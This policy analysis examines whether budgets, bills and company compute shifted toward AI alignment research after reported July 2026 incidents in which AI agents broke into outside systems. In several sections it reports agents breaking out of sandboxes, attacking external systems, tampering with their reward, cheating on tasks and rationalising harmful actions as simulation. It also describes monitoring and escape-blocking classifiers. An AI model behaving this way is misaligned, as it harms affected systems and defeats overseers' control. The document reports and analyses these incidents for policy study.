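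The higher figures were all first proposed before the break-ins. In early June a 269-page draft bill on AI would have provided $100 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Later that month Obernolte offered an amendment that would have raised the funding in his own bill from $20 million to the same amount. He withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. A text of the bill dated 16 June, from the House Science Committee (2026), would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study the question and recommend a sum. Obernolte mentioned $100 million again in July, using the breach to support an estimate he had already made.

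Kingdon's theory of ready-made proposals fits this history up to a point. Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and a Senate bill to write the centre into law dates from February. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* traces the Senate bill back to a version that cleared committee in 2024. Proposals, sponsors and a frightening event were all present in July, but no bill had passed by early December.

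Passing Obernolte's bill would still leave the centre's priorities open. The bill aims to continue American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. "Evaluation" could mean either alignment research or AI security, and "development" would cover work on making models more capable. If Congress gave the centre $100 million for that purpose, an outsider could not tell from the law how much would go to alignment research.

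The centre might also struggle to use a large funding increase quickly. One director lost the job in April within days of starting, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. More money could pay for better salaries, but it would not settle who runs the centre or whether it publishes its results.

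#### What the Senate proposed in November

On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft of the bill that funds NIST. The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary lists AI among several fields the money should support but does not name the testing centre. NIST received $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $1.2 billion for scientific and technical research, so the proposal looks like a cut unless the two totals cover different accounts.

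If the committee's longer explanatory statement gives an amount for the centre, that amount would only be guidance attached to a draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) marked the text of the bill as a draft for its own members and staff, and the date line has "June" with the day left blank. Staff may have reused an old template, but the date suggests that they began the draft before the break-ins. The November publication date is therefore poor evidence that the incidents influenced the bill's contents.

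By 3 December Congress had still not decided what would happen when funding ran out on the 11th, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable and that the White House had suggested running it until 31 March. A stopgap to that date at last year's rate would give the centre about $5 million for the first six months of fiscal 2027.

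The administration could have asked for an exception. On 23 November it sent Congress a 12-page list of increases and new programmes it wanted in the stopgap. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, describes requests for $5 billion for missile defence, more than $2 billion for fighting wildfires, and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious disease, but mentions none for the testing centre or AI safety. He covers only the notable items, so he may have left out a small request.

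### CISA's increase and the cut it reverses

CISA is the only agency in the table for which appropriators proposed more money after July. The Senate committee's $2.68 billion is about $77 million above the fiscal 2026 level, and its statement proposes more than $60 million to fill critical positions, according to MeriTalk. The committee's figure exceeds the White House request by much more, because the administration wanted to cut CISA by $385 million and remove about 867 positions, as MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reported after a confirmation hearing on 19 November. The House committee had approved a cut of roughly 10 per cent in June, a figure that Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity* (2026) attributes to a Democrat who voted against the bill.

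The share of the $2.68 billion that counts as a response to AI incidents depends on what the senators would have proposed without those incidents. The table uses the fiscal 2026 level of about $2.60 billion as the starting point for all three changes. That is only roughly right, because CISA had no full-year 2026 budget when the White House drew up its request.

| What senators would have done without the incidents | CISA's budget in that case | Largest possible effect of the incidents |
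|---|---|---|
| Accept the White House request | $2.22 billion | $462 million |
| Accept the House committee's cut | $2.34 billion | $337 million |
| Keep the budget level | $2.60 billion | $77 million |
| Propose the same increase | $2.68 billion | Nothing |

The lower rows are more believable. The year before, the administration had asked for even deeper staff cuts, of 1,083 positions, and both parties objected, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. Senators had therefore resisted such requests before any AI agent broke into Hugging Face. CISA had also lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025, which is a good reason to pay for hiring in any year.

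The Senate draft reserves at least $5 million for AI-enabled security tests, including staged attacks on agencies' systems, to help agencies secure their own AI tools and resist attackers who use AI. This counts as AI security under every criterion in the previous section. The minimum equals half of the testing centre's annual budget, and it would go to an agency with no particular responsibility for whether a developer's models follow instructions.

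Senate appropriators raised the same worry in the bill that funds the Treasury. They were concerned that AI models could attack banks through zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. They asked for a briefing within 180 days but left the Treasury's cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

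Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, may not press for more money either. He told senators that he would first look for gaps and ask for money if he found any. He also doubted that spending more necessarily improves security. The same doubt applies to alignment research, though the senators had specific CISA programmes in mind, such as those that warn states and utilities about threats.

### Bills offered after July

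Bills show which agencies legislators turned to after July better than budgets do, because members can write a bill in weeks. The table lists the six main bills reported between September and November.

| Bill | Agency with a new or firmer role | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department and National Security Agency (NSA) | Compulsory government review of powerful models before release |
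| CHINA FIREWALL Act | None in particular | Ban on Chinese open-weight models on government devices |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | CISA | Board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI |
| AI INSIGHT Act | CISA | Help for agencies in monitoring and controlling AI agents on their networks |
| SECURE IT Act | Homeland Security, acting through CISA | Legal basis for its existing responsibility for the IT industry |
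| BRIDGE AI Act | CISA | Trial programme to recruit AI specialists |

None of the provisions that ExecutiveGov and MeriTalk describe would pay for alignment research. Four of the six bills strengthen CISA or its parent department, and the most ambitious gives the technical work to the NSA, an intelligence agency.

The ROOT CAUSE Act comes closest to supporting alignment research, although it provides no research grants. Its board would establish the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. In an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, the board would have to ask why the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, and it might publish evidence that researchers could otherwise get only from OpenAI. But the board could open an investigation only after a majority vote, and it would be part of an agency that specialises in networks. Investigators with that background could reasonably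 stop once they had explained how the agents got out.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. Reviewers would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's list of the review's subjects does not include whether the model stays within its instructions. A review just before release would also have come too late to prevent the July break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests.

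The bill still goes well beyond existing policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary access for up to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licensing. Under the bill, the government would have to review every powerful model and would need people who can do it, so the bill could create demand for research on testing methods even though it provides no research grants.

The BRIDGE AI Act might draw staff away from alignment research, a loss that budget tables would not show. It would bring specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies, where alignment researchers also work. If such people are as scarce as Kratsios described, each one who moves to CISA leaves one fewer for a testing centre or a university group.

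#### Committees and their agencies

The bills fit the idea of a policy monopoly, in which a committee's definition of a problem favours its own agencies. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee described a cybersecurity problem and proposed powers for CISA, while the science committee described a need for testing and standards and proposed a permanent centre at Commerce. House leaders also sent the Gottheimer bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

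A more mundane explanation is that committees generally handle bills only within their own areas. A member of the Homeland Security Committee who cared deeply about alignment would still find it easier to write a bill about CISA. Showing that members were defending territory would require evidence that they had opposed a rival's approach. The reported lobbying in November against a special House panel on AI is such evidence, but it comes from a single news report about some incoming leaders.

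The clearest recorded dispute is over the Pentagon's money. House appropriators called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated" and objected that it involved different timetables, committees and approval rules. Moving the spending into annual bills, as Senate appropriators proposed, would also return control of it to the appropriators. Concern about coordination and a desire for control would both lead them to object, so it is impossible to tell from this dispute which mattered more.

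All of these bills will lapse unless they become law by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A new sponsor can reintroduce them, but the Republicans who wrote the CISA bills will no longer chair the committees that decide which bills move forward. Gottheimer, a Democrat, will be in a stronger position. His priorities for the next Congress include national security, infrastructure, child protection and accountability for rogue AI agents. Of all the reported plans, the last of these priorities is the closest to alignment.

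### Britain's institute and its Alignment Project

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, more than a year before the July incidents. Ministers said it would focus on dangers with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on freedom of speech. The institute continued to support alignment research after the change. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The fund started with £15 million from British and foreign public bodies, companies and charities.

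The institute also has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which puts the British figure near $80 million. Since the American economy is roughly eight times as large, Britain spends about sixty times as much on its institute relative to national income. This comparison understates American spending because it leaves out NIST's other AI research and National Science Foundation grants. An accurate comparison would add up everything each government spends on testing and controlling AI, but the two countries do not report it in matching categories.

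A single ratio from November cannot show whether Britain raised its budget after July. An increase would also be hard to interpret, because the institute was already growing into a large research organisation before the incidents. The Alignment Project, like Obernolte's bill, is not an example of money given in response to an incident. No particular harmful event prompted it, and it began a year too early to have been caused by these incidents.

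The British project has a narrow written purpose and an organisation that knows the field. If British ministers wanted to respond to the next incident with alignment research, they could enlarge a fund that already exists and has proposals to choose from. American legislators would have to create a fund or leave the choice to an agency whose main job is something else. Under Kingdon's theory, money released after an incident should therefore reach alignment research more easily in Britain. Budgets from the next few years could test this.

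The American centre's name changes are weak evidence of a turn away from alignment. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and then began funding alignment research on a larger scale.

### Public money after deepfakes and harm to children

Fake recordings and sexual images have caused several AI scandals with identifiable victims, so content moderation has had more chances than alignment to attract research money after an incident. If governments funded research in response to such scandals, their budgets should include programmes to detect or remove fakes. The United States has mostly responded with rules rather than research funding.

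In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that using AI-generated voices in automated calls without consent was illegal. Two years later, negotiators of the fiscal 2026 budget praised the ruling and worried that the technology was becoming harder to detect. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) reports that they directed the commission to brief Congress within 60 days, but it mentions no money for detection.

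Congress responded to sexual deepfakes with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images generated by AI, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. The act assigned enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission but did not set up a research programme. Platforms bear most of the cost because they have to receive the requests, check them and take down the copies.

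Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also makes platforms pay. It requires them to reduce illegal material and protect children, and the regulator, Ofcom, recovers its costs through fees on the largest ones. An exception is the AI Security Institute, which gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office when it took its new name. The team's subjects included the use of AI to make images of child abuse. This is public money for research on a content harm, but it is part of a security programme and would be hard to separate from the rest of the institute's budget.

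American politics was turning against efforts to moderate what people post. The White House wanted to close CISA's election security programme, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had told Congress that the programme infringed the free speech rights of Trump's supporters during the 2024 elections. An official who expected similar objections would hesitate to present incident money as a fund for content moderation. Work against sexual images of children is less contentious, since almost nobody defends such images. Gottheimer included child protection among his priorities, which suggests that both parties could agree on it.

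Some content work might still enter through the testing centre. The Senate bill of February 2026 would have NIST develop standards for detecting synthetic content and for watermarking (embedding a hidden signal that identifies material as AI-generated). It would also require tools for staged attacks and protections against AI-assisted weapons. If Congress passed the bill and kept the centre's budget at $10 million, these duties would compete for the same staff. A scandal over fake images could then draw effort away from tests of rogue agents without changing the budget.

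Public budgets offer little support for the prediction that incident money would flow to content moderation. This is probably because content harms usually involve a company that legislators can order to act, which costs the government almost nothing. Legislators could treat alignment the same way, by requiring developers to test their models and report failures. Someone would still need to fund research that no developer could be ordered to complete because nobody yet knows how to do it.

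### Diversion, scarcity or delay

One can read the American record as diversion in progress. OpenAI itself called its breach a failure of alignment as well as security, yet the proposals that followed concerned network defence, reviews of dangerous abilities and a larger cybersecurity workforce. On this reading, committees chose where money would go before any appeared, by deciding what kind of problem they had seen.

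Diversion, as defined here, means spending money provided in response to an incident on something other than its intended purpose. Congress had approved no such incident money by early December. CISA's proposed funding increase would go to the agency's own work, as senators intended. The bills reflect a narrow diagnosis of the problem, which may lead to poor policy but does not count as diversion.

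Scarcity describes the period better than diversion does. The Senate's reserve of at least $5 million for security tests is the only sum in the first table that is both new since July and specifically about AI. Even if all of it had been taken from alignment research, the loss would have been less than half of what the National Science Foundation spent on its 2023 programme for safe learning systems. The large figures, $5 billion and $46 billion, were for other purposes from the start, so counting them as AI safety money would wrongly suggest that funds had been diverted from alignment.

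It is partly too early to judge, because the fiscal 2027 budget was well advanced by July, an election intervened, and most stopgap funding laws exclude new programmes. After Zika reached the Americas, Congress took seven months to approve the money President Obama requested, and research grants take longer still.

But a government can move faster when it chooses to. Federal biodefense spending almost quadrupled in the fiscal year of the anthrax letters. Those letters killed people soon after a far deadlier attack, while the break-ins of July 2026 killed nobody and most of the public never felt their effects. The White House also had a chance to act in November, when it listed exceptions to the stopgap, but the reported items suggest that it used the list for missiles, ships and wildfires.

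The scarcity and delay explanations are therefore both partly right, but they lead to different predictions. The president's fiscal 2028 request, normally due in early February 2027, will be the first full budget that officials could write with the July incidents in mind. If it again leaves the testing centre near $10 million and proposes no alignment programme elsewhere, delay will be a much weaker explanation. A large sum for "AI security" or "AI safety" would finally give an auditor money to trace, starting with which of those phrases the appropriators chose.

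## Company and foundation money after AI incidents

AI companies can reassign people and computing power within days, without waiting for an appropriation. Their decisions after July 2026 are therefore better evidence of how incidents shift research resources than any public budget so far. Anthropic and OpenAI both repaired their defences and paused some training. Anthropic also described new alignment research but gave no figure for added alignment staff or computing power.

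### Anthropic's 150 engineers

The best-known number is the roughly 150 product engineers who had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the company's response to the break-ins. However, the engineers began moving in April, as Fortune (2026) noted, and Anthropic did not discover the break-ins until late July.

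Anthropic's security team had concluded that a new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's monitoring was no longer adequate for its own agents. No particular harmful event prompted the decision to commit engineers' time, so that time does not count as spending in response to an incident.

The transfer was also temporary. Researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. As a result of the effort, the company's computing clusters block outbound traffic by default, and fewer accounts have access to its models' weights. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and the break-ins happened in that setting.

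After finding the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules used in training. Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to install monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computers where models run.

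Anthropic also revised its July view that the failure was mainly operational. By the end of August it blamed operational security and two alignment problems. The models kept believing they were in a simulation after seeing evidence of the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

To study the causes, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The model before this training and several public models did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but it cannot show how much of the July behaviour came from it, because the researchers had concentrated the flaws on purpose.

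Some of the alignment work also began before July. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for repair. In a September follow-up, it reported that it had added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents and was still expanding its alignment training.

### OpenAI's response, and what lasted

According to Fortune, OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the model if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some training. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training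 run on hold until 28 August.

| Measure | Company | Began | Type | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic | April | Security repair | Most teams finished by early summer |
| Researchers moved to safeguards and security | Anthropic | April | Security repair | Temporary, number not given |
| Freeze on changes to training environments | Anthropic | April | Pause for alignment repairs | About a month |
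| Pause in riskier training environments | Anthropic | After the July discoveries | Pause | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Pause in reinforcement learning for release | OpenAI | By August | Pause | Two weeks |
| Real-time monitoring of agents | Both | After the July discoveries | Security repair | Continuing |
| More alignment training and new tests | Anthropic | By September | Alignment work | Continuing, amount not given |

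A pause does not fund anything by itself, because the company can use the idle chips to serve customers or for another training run. Only the item in the last row of the table could turn out to be a lasting alignment budget, and that row lists no amount.

### Six per cent of research computing power

Anthropic has published the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety, a figure that could eventually reveal a shift. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reports on how companies divide their computing power. In one sample week in July, the safety share was about 6 per cent, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, it was 12 per cent. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability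 equally was counted as capability work.

One week of data cannot show a trend, and staff labelled the work on a best-effort basis. If the next figure were 9 per cent, some of the increase might come from better labels. Anthropic also warned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

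Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). At least 73 per cent of its computing expense went to uses other than paying customers. If all of that had gone to research, and the July share had applied throughout, safety work would have received about $390 million in six months. That estimate is probably too high because the 73 per cent includes computing for free users. One extra percentage point for safety would be worth up to $65 million every six months, more than six times what the American government's testing centre receives in a year.

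Anthropic has not confirmed any such sum. The draft prospectus for its stock market listing gave no figure for safety research spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the final version played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

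### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI made a much larger promise about alignment in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. No incident prompted the pledge, but its history shows how well a company keeps such a commitment when other teams want the same chips.

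The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023, so it would not grow with later purchases. If a company's capacity doubles every year, a fifth of the original stock is 2.5 per cent of the total after three years. OpenAI also left unclear whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout or receive that amount of computing in total by 2027.

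Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

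That summer Altman described the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This version is much easier to meet, although it sounds more generous because it no longer refers to the 2023 stock of computing power. "Safety efforts" could include misuse filters, security tests and user monitoring, none of which was the superalignment team's job, so a company could reach 20 per cent by relabelling work it already did.

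The shortage probably reflected OpenAI's priorities. By one estimate, cited in Gan's paper (described below), about three quarters of the company's 2024 spending on computing went to research and development. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish what alignment research received. Until it does, outsiders can rely only on statements by former staff and the company's chief executive.

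### Grants after harm to users, and foundation money

When chatbots harm their users, research money can go to mental health instead of alignment. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, and in December it offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the grants, but they were meant for research relevant to the hazard, so it would be unfair to call them diversion. Research on how models respond to people in distress might also improve the models' behaviour.

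In February 2026, without an incident to prompt it, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to Britain's Alignment Project, nearly four times the maximum for the mental health grants.

Foundation money is harder to connect with the events of July 2026, because large funders had already chosen their purposes. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health and "AI resilience". The foundation compared resilience to the cybersecurity industry that developed around the internet, so it could spend all the resilience money on network defence and stay within its stated purpose.

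It is unclear whether any foundation has increased its planned funding because of the break-ins, so an alignment grant made in late 2026 was not necessarily a response to them.

### Who should give up the computing power

If a company wants more safety research, it has to use fewer chips for something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether those chips should come from those serving customers or those used for capabilities research.

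In his model, a company divides its computing power among capabilities research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that *x + s + i = 1*. The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. AI then advances over 18 months from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. During that time, the risk of losing control of it is

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

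Here *h* is the risk from each month spent at a given level of ability, *k* is the risk from each step forward, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk. Slowing capabilities research gives *S* more time to grow but also adds months of exposure to *h*.

A regulator in the model wants to reduce total risk without making customers lose more than a fixed amount of value. In the main case, that limit is 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Value rises with the square root of customers' computing power, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 per cent reaches this limit. Safety research then gets 14.8 per cent, and no advance in AI is delayed.

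Taking chips for safety from capabilities research delays better models and the day when the company finishes that research and can turn its research chips over to customers. Gan finds that whether capabilities research should give up chips depends on how many of them customers could then use. If customers could use nearly all of them, delay causes a large loss and the chips for safety should come from customers, but if customers could use none, the loss is small and capabilities research should give up chips too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 per cent after the research is finished.

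| Allocation | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capabilities research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, with most safety research early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

The third row applies only if customers could not use the freed chips. In these examples, timing matters more than the source of the chips, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk.

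Gan's assumptions about the present favour taking chips from capabilities research. When that research uses more than 64 per cent of a company's computing power, a small cut causes so little delay that research is the better source in every case. At Anthropic, 73 per cent of computing expense did not go to paying customers, which is above the 64 per cent threshold, although research alone may be below it. Capabilities research would also be the better source in every case if customers could lose more than about 30 per cent of their value.

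The catastrophe figures are assumptions. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Starting from 25 per cent instead lowers the last row to about 14 per cent but does not change where the chips should come from. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the research does. If the danger continues, the constant rule that takes chips from customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent. The paper is therefore more useful for deciding where to take chips from than for predicting what they would achieve.

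The model also assumes that a regulator can observe each use of the chips and enforce the division. No regulator has that power now. As Gan points out, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

### The case for security repairs first

The companies' best defence is that they had to stop the break-ins before they could study them. Blocking a test computer's internet access works the same day, whatever the model's reasons for misbehaving, whereas alignment research may take years and may fail. Researchers also need monitoring to find the behaviour they want to explain. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

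This is a good argument about what to do first, but a weaker reason to stop there. The same letter quotes Anthropic's account of a model that correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A better sandbox would have contained that model without correcting its reasoning. Anthropic accepts that containment does not address why the models acted as they did.

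Anthropic's experience in the spring also shows how a company that puts security first can end up working only on security. When the security work was done, the engineers returned to their products. To show that it had moved on to alignment, a company would have to publish how many alignment staff it had, and their share of computing power, for several months before and after July. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* already sorts its goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, so the company could report staff and computing power under the same headings.

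Outsiders currently rely on much poorer measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates what share of companies' publications are about safety by having a language model classify the titles. It found that Anthropic's share was falling before the incidents, but this may only mean that the company had begun to publicise its products more.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company report every two weeks on how it uses its chips, estimate the error in its figures, and have an outside auditor check them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, with a project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. Reports like these could test Larsen's 2022 forecast that a warning shot would move most of OpenAI's resources to alignment.

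Alignment research would still need to be separated from security research, because Dean and Larsen count both as "non-capabilities" if the work does little to make models more capable. Accuracy is a harder problem. Dean and Larsen think a thorough audit could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. In their example of a company's report, all non-capabilities research uses only 4 per cent of computing power. If the 6 per cent refers to the company's total computing power, an auditor could detect a large cut in capabilities research but could miss a doubling of alignment research.
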